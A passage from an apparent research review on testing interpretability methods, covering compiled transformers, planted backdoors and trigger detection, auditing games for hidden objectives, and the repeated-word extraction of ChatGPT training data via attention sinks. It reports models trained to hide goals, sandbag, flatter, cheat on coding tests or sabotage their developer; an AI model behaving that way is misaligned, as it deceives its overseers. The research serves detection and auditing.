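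We know from the architecture that the query and key components of attention determine where to attend, while the value and output components determine what information to move, so this difference is a useful check on the method. Damaging the query component produced symptoms similar to damaging the key component, and the value and output components were similarly paired, which matches their known functions. Roll and colleagues treat this finer grouping as speculative. For the more interesting claims, such as early layers handling meaning, there is no known design to check against.

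### Transformers with a known program

Tracr (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023), the compiler mentioned earlier, produces a transformer whose design is known. It starts from a program in RASP, a small language whose operations correspond to the parts of a transformer. Operations that treat each position separately become MLPs, and operations that combine information across positions become attention heads. Each variable in the program gets its own dimensions in the residual stream.

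The main example computes, at each position, the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". For the string "xacx", an MLP first marks each "x" with a 1 and everything else with a 0, giving 1, 0, 0, 1. An attention head then averages these marks over all positions up to the current one, giving 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2. The computation needs only one working MLP and one working head.

Because we know the design, we can predict what a lesion will do. If we remove the MLP's output, every mark is 0, so the head averages zeros and the model answers 0 everywhere. If we remove the head's output instead, nothing writes an answer to the residual stream, and the model again answers 0 everywhere. The two lesions break different steps but produce identical failures on every input, so someone who saw only the wrong answers could not tell them apart.

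Activation patching is more informative here. If the model averages the marks, changing the mark on the "a" in "xacx" from 0 to 1 should raise the last answer from 1/2 to 3/4. A model that computed the fraction in some other way would be unlikely to produce that change.

However, compiled models are very unlike trained ones. Most of their weights are zero, and they keep every variable separate, whereas trained networks often pack many features into the same dimensions. Lindner and colleagues tried to make compiled models more realistic by compressing the residual stream, but the compressed models didn't always run the known program. A compressed sorting model was almost perfectly accurate, yet its layer outputs had a similarity of only about 0.8 to the original's, where 1 would be a match. It had apparently begun to store each token's target position as a single number instead of using a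 separate dimension for each possible position. Measuring accuracy alone would not have revealed this change. Lindner and colleagues recommend treating success on compiled models as only a minimum requirement for an interpretability method.

InterpBench, a benchmark by Gupta and colleagues, is a compromise between realism and certainty. It contains 86 trained transformers, 85 of which learned to reproduce the internal steps of Tracr programs. During training, the researchers applied matching activation patches to the compiled Tracr model and the new one, and rewarded the new model for giving the same answer. They trained their main 16 models until the answers always matched on a held-out set of inputs.

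They then used these models to grade automatic methods for finding circuits. ACDC, which removes connections and checks the effect on the output, clearly beat node subnetwork probing (p ≈ 0.0004). An earlier comparison, on models whose circuits were known less reliably, had given a much less clear result.

InterpBench's penalty on components outside the circuit works for ordinary inputs to the task, but Gupta and colleagues note that it may not work for others. If an investigator makes an InterpBench model fail with a strange input, the cause may lie in a component outside the known circuit.

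Compiled transformers would be a good place to test failure-based claims directly, by giving someone only a model's errors and asking for its program. Lindner and colleagues and Gupta and colleagues instead use known programs to study or grade methods that examine a model's internals. *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers* (2024) is about recovering programs from compiled transformers, but decompiling ordinarily starts from the weights rather than the model's mistakes. An experiment on errors would take fairly little effort. Researchers could compile a few dozen programs, damage each model or give it inputs it can't handle, and judge the guessed programs with the blind scoring and shuffling described earlier.

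## Planted triggers and planted objectives

Compiled transformers are far simpler than a chatbot, so to study a known cause in a full-sized language model, researchers train the cause into it. They often use a backdoor (also called a trojan), which makes the model misbehave when a particular trigger appears in its input. They can then give the model to an investigator who doesn't know the trigger, allow any method of provoking the behaviour, and score whether the investigator finds what they planted.

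Some early tests of this kind used image classifiers. *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023) points out that most researchers evaluate interpretability tools in ad hoc ways, and planted trojans offer a common standard. *The SaTML '24 CNN Interpretability Competition* (2024) describes a benchmark of 12 trojans that made the classifier mislabel pictures containing a cue, such as a small pasted-on smiley. Crowdworkers with help from interpretability tools picked the right trigger from eight options 49% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing. The competition's organisers call such a test a basic sanity check, because many real bugs don't resemble trojans.

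### The Trojan Detection Challenge

The 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge, held at the NeurIPS machine learning conference, scored investigators separately on causing a behaviour and on identifying its planted cause. The organisers trained 1,000 triggers into Pythia, an open language model, ten for each of 100 harmful outputs. In one example from *Takeaways from the NeurIPS 2023 Trojan Detection Competition* (Straznickas, Thompson and Sklar, 2024), an innocent remark about investing made the model print a command that alters a computer's system files.

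Competitors had a lot of help. They received the weights of both the altered and original models, the full list of harmful outputs, and all the triggers for 20 of those outputs. They had to find the 800 triggers for the other 80 outputs.

Maloyan, Verma and colleagues (2024), in *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models*, explain the two scores. For the first, which I'll call elicitation, the organisers ran the model on each proposed trigger and measured how closely its output matched the target. For the second, recall, they compared the proposed triggers with the planted ones. If $Y$ is the set of planted triggers for one output and $X$ is the set of proposals, then

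$$\text{Recall} = \frac{1}{|Y|} \sum_{y \in Y} \max_{x \in X} \text{BLEU}(x, y),$$

where BLEU is a standard measure of how many short sequences of words two texts share. Each planted trigger therefore counts according to the proposal that comes closest to it, and finding all of them word for word would score 1.

The winning entry scored 0.987 on elicitation and 0.167 on recall. Random sentences in the style of the known triggers would have scored between 0.14 and 0.17 on recall, according to Maloyan and colleagues, because short sentences share some words by chance. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) puts this baseline at 0.14. So the best competitors could elicit almost every harmful output, but they recovered the planted triggers only about as well as random guessing would. Straznickas and colleagues, whose team won the track for the smaller model,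 say that nobody found the intended triggers.

The searches could succeed completely yet reveal little about the planted triggers because they looked for any text that made the target output likely, and the number of possible texts is huge. A model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has about 3 × 10²³ possible five-token inputs. If only one in 10¹⁸ of them happened to force a given output, there would still be about 300,000 accidental triggers of that length, compared with ten planted ones. A search that stops at the first trigger it reaches will almost certainly stop at an accidental one.

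The planted triggers also didn't reliably work better than the accidental ones. Straznickas and colleagues started their search at triggers they already knew, to see whether it would stay there. In the final version of the smaller model, it stayed at only about a third of them and moved from the rest to other text that made the output even more likely. In the version that competitors practised on, it stayed at 5.5%. Maloyan and colleagues tried several other measures of a good trigger, and none singled out the planted ones.

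Forcing the output therefore doesn't distinguish a planted trigger from an accidental one. The investigator needs some property that only the planted ones have.

There was one hint that such a property exists. Straznickas and colleagues could find a trigger for one output faster by starting from a known trigger for an unrelated output, and sometimes they needed only one to three steps. They suspect that training had connected the trojans inside the model, but they didn't find out how. The organisers had also trained the models to resist standard searches, which frustrated the team's attempts to work out what had changed inside the models.

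The recall score is fairly crude because it is based on shared wording. Someone who works out what the triggers have in common, for example, gets no credit for it, so the score could miss some partial knowledge. It may also be that no method could have done much better. Maloyan and colleagues mention a theoretical result that someone can plant an undetectable backdoor in certain simple models if standard cryptographic assumptions hold, though nobody had shown this for transformers.

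### ToxScreen

*ToxScreen*, a later paper by Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026), gives the investigator much less information. The investigator has the model's weights and knows which behaviour to worry about, but has no training data, no clean copy of the model and no examples of triggers, and isn't sure that the model has a backdoor.

They built about 800 backdoored models from six chatbots with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The backdoors made a model comply with harmful requests, label harmful messages as safe, adopt a negative tone, or speak badly of one named person. Some triggers were single tokens, and others were a phrase, a group of related names or a style of slang. When the behaviour was speaking badly of a person, the trigger was that person being the topic. For each configuration, they trained a matched clean model on the same data without the poisoned examples.

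The backdoors didn't always work. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the best backdoor for negative tone succeeded only 8% of the time, although the one against the named person succeeded every time. It is unfair to penalize a search for missing a trigger that has no effect.

Prompt optimisation, which did very well on elicitation in 2023, starts with some text and repeatedly adjusts it to make the unwanted behaviour more likely. Hughes and colleagues tried an ordinary version and one that also targeted the model's internal representation of refusal. Both found jailbreaks, and the version that targeted refusal was better at it. But Hughes, Xing and colleagues report in *can we find whether models have been backdoored*, a post about the same project, that both versions recovered the planted trigger 0% of the time.

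A much simpler method did better. The team took about 24,000 random tokens from the vocabulary, added the planted trigger, attached each candidate to about 150 prompts, and ranked them by how often the unwanted behaviour followed. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 settings and in the top three in 17. In three of the models that label messages as safe or unsafe, the trigger flipped the label on 83% to 100% of harmful prompts, and nothing comparable happened in the matched clean models.

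Because the team put the trigger on the list, the scan tests whether an investigator would recognise the trigger after trying it. This test is reasonable for a single token, since an investigator could try the whole vocabulary. It is less reasonable for a phrase, because even 24,000 tokens make 576 million ordered pairs. A trigger based on a style or a topic may not appear on any list.

The scan also fails when almost any token makes the model misbehave. In one case, 97% of random tokens made a Qwen model call a harmful message safe, so the trigger's first-place ranking is uninformative. In another setting, the trigger ranked 345th. Hughes and colleagues say the scan works wherever the backdoor is effective, but that holds only if a backdoor counts as ineffective when random tokens work as well as the trigger. They also point out that a model so easy to jailbreak is suspicious in itself,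 so an investigator could report that something is wrong with it without knowing what.

The third method looks for a property that separates planted triggers from accidental ones. Hughes and colleagues suspected that a jailbreak weakens the model's refusal while the usual machinery is still engaged, whereas a trigger sends the computation around that machinery. They measured refusal as a number $B$, read from the residual stream, and asked how much small changes to the input $x$ alter the influence of the weights $\theta$ on $B$. This is a second derivative, which is why they call the method curvature-based:

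$$M = \frac{\partial^2 B}{\partial \theta \, \partial x}, \qquad \rho(c) = \frac{\sigma_1(c)}{\sigma_1(\varnothing)}.$$

Here $\sigma_1$ is the size of the strongest effect in $M$, with either a candidate $c$ or nothing ($\varnothing$) attached to the prompt. If $\rho(c)$ is well below 1, the candidate has weakened the connection between the input and the weights that normally produce refusal. Keeping only candidates with a low ratio removed most of the jailbreaks and kept nearly all the planted triggers. In the post, combining this ratio with the refusal measure recovered the trigger 42% of the time.

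The gap between 42% and 0% exaggerates the value of curvature, because the curvature method chose from a list of candidates while the optimisers had to build a text from scratch. The plain scan is a better comparison, and it provides evidence that curvature discards false candidates. The paper gives the cutoff for the ratio as 0.70 in one place and 0.80 in another, so it isn't clear that the team fixed it in advance. Still, curvature is an internal measurement that should differ between a trigger and a jailbreak, and prompt optimisation provides no such measurement.

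A more obvious internal check didn't help find backdoors trained to switch off refusal. Researchers can find a direction in a chatbot's activity that corresponds to refusal, then check whether a backdoor changes it. In four of the six models, the size of this direction at each layer was almost identical with and without the backdoor.

The experimenter can be wrong about the planted rule too. Hughes and colleagues trained a backdoor on several ways of referring to Joe Biden. In an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, the names of Donald Trump and Barack Obama also triggered it, up to 97% of the time. The model had learned something like "prominent American politician". An investigator who reported that rule would have described the model correctly but been graded wrong under a strict comparison with the training data.

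They also tried to locate the backdoors by deleting parts of the models. Removing half of the attention heads cut the success rate of the backdoors against refusal from about 21% to 10%, while the model kept about three-quarters of its score on a general exam. This is consistent with a fairly compact mechanism. For the negative-tone backdoors, success rates and exam scores fell together at first. With 90% of the model gone, exam scores were at chance, but the backdoor succeeded 61% to 81% of the time, more often than in the intact model. A model this damaged may produce text that a grader calls negative for reasons unrelated to the trigger, so the result doesn't show that the remaining tenth contains the backdoor.

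*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) recovers the trigger from the altered weights without provoking the behaviour. In its worked example, the method is not given the phrase, its length or the fact that a backdoor exists, yet the token it ranks first out of 49,152 is one of the four in the trigger. A random choice would be right about once in 12,000 attempts. The scoring is also stricter than in the 2023 competition. The researchers trained the same models on decoy phrases that share some of the trigger's wording but lead to honest behaviour, and a method that picks a decoy gets no credit. Otherwise, a method could pass by detecting only that training had made some phrase special.

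### Auditing games

A trigger is a piece of text, but investigators of real models usually want to know something broader, such as whether a model has a concealed goal. In an auditing game, one group trains a hidden objective or behaviour into a model, and another group tries to find out what it is.

The best-known example is *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025). Their model had learned to exploit biases in reward models, the systems that grade a chatbot's replies during training. *Diff Mining* (2026) puts the number of biases at 52. The model was also trained to conceal its objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams looking for the objective found it, and that some teams spent tens of hours on the work.

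The teams' tools included sparse autoencoders, and *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) credits the successes to inspecting the features these autoencoders found. But Marks and colleagues also introduced a method that needs no access to the model's internals: having the chatbot write the user's next message. A model that has learned to hide something when writing as the assistant may reveal it when writing as the user. Four teams are too few to show how much each method contributed, and the same people can't repeat the game once they know the answer.

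*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes a similar game in which the hiding side did better. One team searched ten planted models for those that deliberately underperform on tests. Talking to the models wasn't enough to identify the sandbaggers. The researchers later tried further methods once they knew which models were sandbagging, but they warn that success under those conditions is weak evidence that the methods would have worked in the game itself.

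To run more trials, Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human teams with an AI agent. They trained 14 hidden behaviours into versions of Llama 3.3, a chatbot with 70 billion parameters. One version flatters every user, and another quietly favours Russia's interests in discussions of policy. They planted each behaviour in two ways, using either sample conversations that demonstrated it or 40,000 invented documents describing a chatbot that behaves that way. They then used two methods to train the models not to confess, which gave 56 models.

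The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a fairly small model from Anthropic. It could always chat with the target and set the target's instructions, and in most runs it had one extra tool. At the end of each run, it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and another model judged whether any of them was right. Each combination of target and tool was run 16 times.

| Extra tool | Runs with a correct guess |
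|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing plain text, with prompts from a helper model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Starting the target's reply for it, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from an automated tester | 30.9% |
| Steering the target's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

An agent with ten guesses per run could get some behaviours right without learning much about the target, especially common ones such as flattery. One way to estimate how often this happens would be to score the guesses about each target against another target's behaviour. The differences between tools are easier to interpret than the absolute scores, since the number of guesses and the judge were the same for every tool.

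Ordinary conversation was enough to find behaviours that show up in ordinary replies, such as flattery and self-promotion. The largest gains came from pushing the target out of its usual role repeatedly, in different ways. One model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and treated everyone else normally. The agent rarely discovered this through conversation, and none of the internal tools helped. When the agent had the target write users' messages, the target invented users who claimed to work at Anthropic. The agent then compared how the target treated people from different companies, and found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version and 14 of 16 on another.

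Tools for examining the models' internals helped less. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession. They made almost no difference on the equivalent models that had learned from conversations, and they lowered success by about four percentage points on models with the stronger training against confession.

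Tools that inspect a model's internals could still help a lot in some cases. One target criticised regulation of AI whenever the conversation turned to specific legislation. The agent found this behaviour in only 1 of 16 runs by chatting with the target. With a sparse autoencoder, it saw features related to AI governance and criticism of government, asked the target about policy, and found the behaviour in 8 runs. Even in this case, having the target continue plain text worked better, revealing the behaviour in 15 runs.

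These results measure how well a small agent used the tools, which isn't quite the same as what the tools revealed. One model cheated on programming problems by writing code that passed the tests without solving the problems. The autoencoder showed features related to the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. A human expert might have done better. However, the team made the agent's task easier by first filtering the autoencoder's output, which was too long and noisy to use raw.

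Honesty steering produced a more worrying error. When Sheshadri and colleagues pushed a target's activations towards honesty, it often admitted to misconduct that it hadn't learned, and the agent wasted time on these false leads. Someone who saw only the steered transcripts could take an induced confession as evidence of what the model had learned. We know these confessions were false only because the experimenters knew what they had planted.

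Other audits have used smaller sets of models. Anthropic's *building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that an agent holding hundreds of conversations in parallel found 7 of 10 planted behaviours. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) had a person work with an auditing agent on five models, three of which had been trained to sabotage Anthropic. The pair identified all three and flagged neither of the harmless models. Random guessing would get all five right once in 32 attempts. Including harmless models makes this a better test than one in which every model has something to find, although the saboteurs weren't trained to hide what they were doing.

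As with other planted behaviours, an investigator can win any of these games without knowing which components are responsible.

### Are planted models too easy?

The main objection to this evidence is that planting a behaviour leaves marks that a naturally acquired behaviour might not. Researchers usually plant a behaviour by training a finished model a little further (finetuning it) on a narrow set of examples. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, studied 33 models made this way. They ran each finetuned model and the original model on 10,000 passages of web text unrelated to the planted behaviour. For each of the first five tokens, they subtracted the original's activations from the finetuned model's and averaged the difference over the passages.

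This average often revealed the subject of the finetuning, though it should contain little of interest if finetuning changed the model only on relevant inputs. The researchers decoded it into words with methods such as the logit lens, and for a model that had learned false facts about baking cakes, the top words were about cooking. They also added the average difference back into the models as they generated text. One model had been trained only on sequences of numbers, which had given it a preference for cats. With the difference added, it responded to a request for a joke about a barista and a physicist by starting to write about "cozy cat coffee".

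An AI agent with this information was more than twice as good as agents that could only chat with the models at identifying the general purpose of the finetuning, and more than 30 times better at identifying specific details.

An internal tool that correctly identifies a planted behaviour may have found the behaviour's mechanism, or only a residue of the training data that is present on every input. If it found only the residue, it could fail on a model that picked up the same behaviour gradually from a huge and varied body of text, because that model might have the mechanism without the residue. Minder and colleagues think the residue is a form of overfitting to whatever the training examples have in common. When they removed it, the models did worse on the finetuning data and better on unrelated text.

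AuditBench provides further evidence for the objection. The same 14 behaviours were much easier to find in some models than in others. When the behaviours were planted with documents and the models had the weaker training against confession, the average success rate across tools was 51.3%. With sample conversations and the stronger training, it was 22.2%, and no tool improved on plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. So a score on planted models depends heavily on how the models were trained, and Sheshadri and colleagues say they don't know which method produces models most like those auditors will face.

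One defence of planted models is that researchers can make them more realistic. Minder and colleagues found that mixing unrelated text into the finetuning data removed most of the residue, though it sometimes weakened the planted behaviour too. *Diff Mining* points out that Minder and colleagues' own method works less well on such models. *How to train your model organism* (2026) recommends choosing a planted model by several criteria, not only by how strongly it shows the behaviour. It also suggests blending the planted model's weights with those of the original model. The criteria correlated with how easy the models were to audit, but the paper doesn't show that one caused the other. It also notes that people might learn to satisfy the criteria without making the models more realistic.

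The other reply is that planted models are useful because they are easy. In their post, Hughes and colleagues concede that their backdoors are unrealistic, but argue that a method that fails on them will probably fail on more sophisticated ones. This is a good argument when the method fails because it searches for the wrong thing, as prompt optimisation did. It is weaker for the vocabulary scan, which failed to pick out some triggers because careless finetuning had left the models open to almost any jailbreak. A skilled attacker would avoid that, since such a vulnerable model might never be deployed. The resulting single-token backdoor could be easier to find, because no other token would have the same effect.

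## A model asked to repeat one word

When ChatGPT is asked to repeat "poem" forever, it drifts into unrelated text. Nobody planted this failure. It arose from ordinary training, so researchers had to discover its mechanism by experiment. It is still useful for comparing an explanation with a mechanism, because several teams studied the main part of the mechanism for reasons unrelated to repeated words.

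### What the outputs showed

Nasr and colleagues, in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, spent about $200 on queries to ChatGPT and recovered over 10,000 distinct pieces of memorised training data. Their most informative result about the cause is that only single-token words made ChatGPT drift away from repeating. With words of more than one token, it either kept repeating or declined to continue. In the related model whose probabilities are available, the chance of another repetition stayed above 99% even after several thousand repeats of a two- or three-token word.

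This contrast counts against two of the obvious explanations. If the instruction lost its influence because it was too far back, longer words should fail sooner, since they put more tokens between the instruction and the current position. If training had discouraged long repetition, it should have discouraged repeating longer words too. But the outputs don't show what is special about a run of identical tokens, and Nasr and colleagues say they can't explain the contrast.

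### What they had already seen inside a model

Nasr and colleagues suggested why the model drifts. Developers usually join several documents into one training example, with a special marker between them, and the model learns to ignore everything before the marker. The researchers suspected that a long run of one token has a similar effect, so the model continues as if it were starting a new document.

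The researchers based this suggestion partly on the internals of LLaMA 7B, an open model that also drifts, because they couldn't look inside ChatGPT. An attention head sets its attention weights by comparing a "query" vector from the current position with a "key" vector from each available position. As a word repeated, its queries in LLaMA's last layer quickly became similar to the query of the beginning marker, the special token at the start of a LLaMA text. This didn't happen in text sampled normally from the model.

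We therefore can't say they inferred the resemblance to the start of a text from the failure. They found it as a correlation inside LLaMA and didn't alter the queries to see whether the drift stopped. LLaMA also drifted without producing any training data, so it is an imperfect substitute for ChatGPT.

### Attention sinks

Two months earlier, Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, had described a strange dependence on the first few tokens of a text. To process very long texts with less computation, they let attention reach only the most recent tokens. They measured the results by perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among, so lower is better. On a long book, Llama-2-13B had a perplexity of 5,158 when it could use only the latest 1,024 tokens, but 5.40 when it could use the first four and the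 latest 1,020. Replacing those first four tokens with line breaks gave 5.60, so their content hardly mattered.

Xiao and colleagues explain this by the rule that a head's attention weights must sum to one, even when no earlier token is relevant. Every later position can attend to the first token, so training tends to direct the spare attention there. They call a token that receives this spare attention an attention sink. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey, defines sinks as tokens that receive a lot of attention but carry little information.

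*When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (Gu, Pang and colleagues, 2024) provides good evidence that the sum-to-one rule helps cause sinks. Models of up to a billion parameters developed no sinks when trained with a form of attention whose weights needn't sum to one.

The first token also has an unusual internal state. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports that its vector in LLaMA-2-7B has enormous values in two fixed dimensions, and that such values stay much the same whatever the text. Yet Gu and colleagues found that the vectors that heads copy from this token are unusually small. A head that attends mostly to the first token therefore adds very little to the residual stream.

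Attention sinks may be useful to the model. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) argues that they keep attention from mixing too much information between positions. In one test on Gemma 7B, changing a single word, such as "greatest" to "best", affected the model's internal states much more when the sink was absent. *Attention Sinks* (2025) proposes that sinks play a more active role, attaching a shared tag to groups of tokens for later layers to use. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) describes a similar disagreement, so the purpose of sinks remains unsettled.

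### How a repeated word becomes a sink

Yona and colleagues connected sinks to the repeated-word failure, mainly by studying LLaMA-2. They started with how the model identifies the first token. This isn't obvious, because LLaMA-2's rotary position encoding adjusts queries and keys according to the distance between two tokens but doesn't label any token as first.

They found that the first attention layer marks the first token by using the fact that a token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. Heads in this layer give most of their weight to tokens other than the current one. The first token has no others available, so all its weight falls on itself, and the layer's output for it differs from its output for later tokens. A single neuron in the first MLP, number 912, separates first tokens from later ones perfectly. This is better evidence than a probe would provide because the neuron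 is already part of the model, but it is still a correlation.

A few neurons in the next layer then enlarge the marked token's state. To find them, Yona and colleagues ranked neurons by how much each added to the residual stream at the beginning marker, then set the activity of the top candidates to zero. Zeroing neurons 7890 and 10411 greatly reduced the size of the beginning marker's state. It also reduced the size of the states of repeated words in runs of 1,200, so the same neurons enlarge both. The experiment measured the size of internal states but not whether the model kept repeating the word.

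A long run of one word gets the same mark because nearly every token available to the first layer is a copy of the current one. Attending to hundreds of copies of "poem" produces almost the same result as attending to one, so the layer treats a late repeat much like a first token. The neurons then enlarge the repeat's state, and heads in later layers attend to it heavily. In the middle layers of LLaMA-2, repeated copies of "the" received about as much attention as the first token of an ordinary sentence.

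### The convergence theorem

Yona and colleagues also prove that this confusion is unavoidable for a sufficiently long run. Let $S_n$ be a text with $k$ prefix tokens followed by $n$ copies of one token, and let $S^*$ be that token on its own. If $T$ is the transformer, then

$$\lim_{n \to \infty} \left\| T(S_n)_{n+k} - T(S^*)_1 \right\| = 0.$$

The first term is the model's final vector for the last copy, and the second is its vector for the token on its own. As the run grows, the two vectors become indistinguishable, and so do the next-token predictions the model makes from them. The prefix contains the instruction to repeat the word, so the instruction's influence disappears too.

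In the simplest case, a head has equal attention scores for every token, so each gets a weight of $1/(n+k)$. If the prefix tokens contribute $\bar{p}$ on average and each copy contributes $v$, the head's output at the last copy is

$$\frac{k}{n+k}\,\bar{p} + \frac{n}{n+k}\,v.$$

When the token appears on its own, the output is $v$. With 10 prefix tokens and 10 repeats, the prefix gets half the attention. With 990 repeats, it gets 1%, and the output is almost exactly $v$.

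Real attention scores aren't equal. If each prefix token gets 100 times the weight of a copy, 10 prefix tokens receive about half the attention beside 990 repeats, and their share falls to 1% only at 99,000 repeats. The proof allows for unequal scores by showing that no token's weight can exceed $e^{\delta}/n$, where $\delta$ is a constant that depends on the model. The difference between the two attention outputs is then at most $2rke^{\delta}/n$, where $r$ is the length of the longest vector a token can contribute. This bound shrinks to zero as $n$ grows, but the theorem doesn't specify how many repeats a particular model needs. In LLaMA-2, the output of the first attention layer came close to its output for the lone token within 500 repeats.

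Yona and colleagues extend the result to many layers by arguing that each layer can magnify a small difference by only a limited amount. Their written proof follows only the last copy, but later layers also read the earlier copies, and the first few of those still reflect the prefix. This gap looks repairable because those few copies receive a shrinking share of the attention.

The theorem also helps explain the contrast that puzzled Nasr and colleagues. When the model repeats a two-token word, about half the available tokens differ from the current one, so the run doesn't come to resemble a single token.

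### Other models and the repair

Yona and colleagues found similar neurons in four models. The table counts layers from zero, so layer 1 is the second layer. The last column gives the range of score changes across five standard benchmarks after the repair described below.

| Model | Repeats needed to create a sink | Layer | Neurons | Change in benchmark scores (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-1 7B | 450 | 2 | 7003 | −1.83 to +0.26 |
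| LLaMA-2 7B | 1,000 | 1 | 7890, 10411 | −0.18 to +0.97 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 4,000 | 1 | 198, 2427 | not reported |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 1,200 | 1 | 7310, 8572 | −1.11 to −0.48 |

The models share the enlargement step, but the first attention layer behaved as described only in LLaMA-2. Even in LLaMA-2, some words, including "dust" and "Another", didn't become sinks when repeated. The theorem allows such exceptions because it establishes only that a long run comes to resemble the word on its own, which needn't have an enlarged state. *House of Cards* (2024) reports that in Mistral-7B an ordinary first token sometimes isn't enlarged, whereas the beginning marker is. The runs in LLaMA-2 may also have been too short for those words to become sinks.

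The repair for LLaMA-2 records neuron 7890's activity at the second token, which normally isn't a sink, and sets the neuron to that value at every later position. The first token remains a sink, but the neuron can no longer turn repeated words into sinks.

The evidence that the repair stops the drift is thin. Yona and colleagues show two examples from LLaMA-1 but don't report how often repeated words caused drift before and after the repair. This matters because the theorem suggests a rival explanation, that the model might drift simply because the prompt loses its influence, with the enlarged states as a side effect. If so, holding one neuron at its ordinary value should make little difference. The two examples favour the sink explanation, but a comparison over a few hundred repeated words would be much more convincing.

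They call the effects on general performance negligible. This is reasonable for LLaMA-2, whose scores rose slightly on four of the five benchmarks. Mistral's scores fell on all five, so the repair may make that model slightly worse.

### How independent is the mechanism?

Much of the evidence for this mechanism comes from ordinary text. Researchers had described sinks and enlarged first tokens before anyone used them to explain repeated words, and later studies support the location of the enlargement. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, 2026) traced it in LLaMA-2-7B to the second layer's MLP, where Yona and colleagues had also found it. Shi, Wang and colleagues (*A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, 2026) found a similarly abrupt increase in newer models such as Qwen3-4B, though the rescaling just before the MLP also contributes.

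Before Yona and colleagues published their explanation, Gu and colleagues found independent evidence for the false marking. They gave several models a text of one token repeated 64 times and measured the share of heads that put more than 30% of their attention, on average, on the first token. In LLaMA-2-7B, that share fell from 92% on natural text to zero, and it also fell to zero in Llama 3 8B and Mistral-7B. They proved that when there is no prefix, every copy has exactly the same internal state in these models. All the copies are enlarged, so the first no longer stands out.

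Other work supports the choice of layer, but the choice of particular neurons depends on Yona and colleagues' own experiments. They picked candidates by their effect on the beginning marker, though they confirmed them partly by checking that ablation shrank the states of repeated words.

By contrast, GPT-2, an older OpenAI model, adds a different learned vector to the token at each position, so copies of a word differ from the start and the convergence theorem doesn't apply. When Gu and colleagues gave GPT2-XL, the largest version, a sequence of one repeated token, the first token was still a sink for 62% of heads, compared with 77% on natural text. When they swapped the position vectors of the first and fifth tokens, the fifth token became a sink for about 58% of heads, and the first was a sink for only 1%.

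In GPT-2, the position vector marks the first token, and repeating a word doesn't reproduce that mark. GPT-2 small uses the same kind of encoding and is much easier to study in detail. If it drifted on single-token words but not on longer ones, false sinks couldn't fully explain the failure. If it didn't drift, that would fit the explanation but be weaker evidence, since GPT-2 small also differs from LLaMA in size and training data.

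Yona and colleagues also used the mechanism to predict new inputs that would make the model fail. In LLaMA-2, different heads in the first layer mark different groups of tokens. This suggested that a text made of different tokens from one group might cause the same error in that layer without any exact repetition. In two short examples, the second token's state was about 75% and 90% as large as the first's, far above the level for ordinary later tokens. The prediction about internal states held in these two examples, but the researchers didn't measure how often such inputs make the model drift or reveal training data, so the prediction that the model would fail remains largely untested.

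This mechanism partly supports the explanation from Nasr and colleagues. Repeated words do come to resemble the start of a text, as the queries in LLaMA had suggested. But the mechanism doesn't require the model to have learned to disregard earlier text after a document marker. The first layer in LLaMA-2 marks any token that comes first, whether or not it is a special marker, and it mistakenly marks a long run of one word in the same way.

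### From the drift to the text

It isn't clear why extra sinks should make a model write something else. If sinks are where heads put spare attention, too many of them might stop heads from collecting the information they need. If sinks attach tags to tokens, the extra ones might attach the wrong tags. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* describes newer designs in which a head can switch off its own output and so doesn't need a sink. Asking those models to repeat a word would be a good test, because they should drift less if sinks cause the drift.

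The mechanism also explains little about which text appears. The theorem implies that a model that has lost its prompt should write whatever it would write after the repeated word alone. This fits some of the ChatGPT results, since prompts with "book" or "poem" produced passages from novels and complete poems. But prompts with "company" produced training data over 164 times more often than prompts with "know", and the mechanism doesn't predict such a large difference.

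ChatGPT had clearly stored the text that it leaked. Nasr and colleagues took 1,000 of the longest leaked passages and gave the model all but the last 50 tokens of each. ChatGPT completed only 3.5% of them correctly, while the related model, which isn't trained for conversation, completed 75%. So training for conversation seems to have made the memorised text hard to reach by ordinary prompting, and the drift made some of it accessible again. This may be because the conversation's formatting is part of the prefix, and its influence fades along with the instruction's.

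Nobody outside OpenAI can check this in ChatGPT, and the evidence from open models is inconclusive. After 50 repeats of "as", Pythia-12b produced a passage about 3D printing that Yona and colleagues matched to a web page in its training data. The passage paraphrases the page, so it is weaker evidence of memorisation than the exact copies from ChatGPT. Yona and colleagues list how attention sinks lead to leaked training data as an open problem.

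## Arithmetic errors and what produces them

Arithmetic errors are easier to study than a chatbot's drift. Each problem has one right answer, a wrong answer shows how far off the model was and in which digit, and a short program can generate thousands of problems. Two patterns in the errors seem especially revealing. A model may solve a problem in one format but fail it in another, which suggests that it may use a different mechanism for each format. Its wrong answers are also often close to the right ones, which suggests that it may be estimating.

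In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) gave three Llama models the same 2,520 multiplications as plain symbols, Python code and word problems. The table shows how many the models got right.

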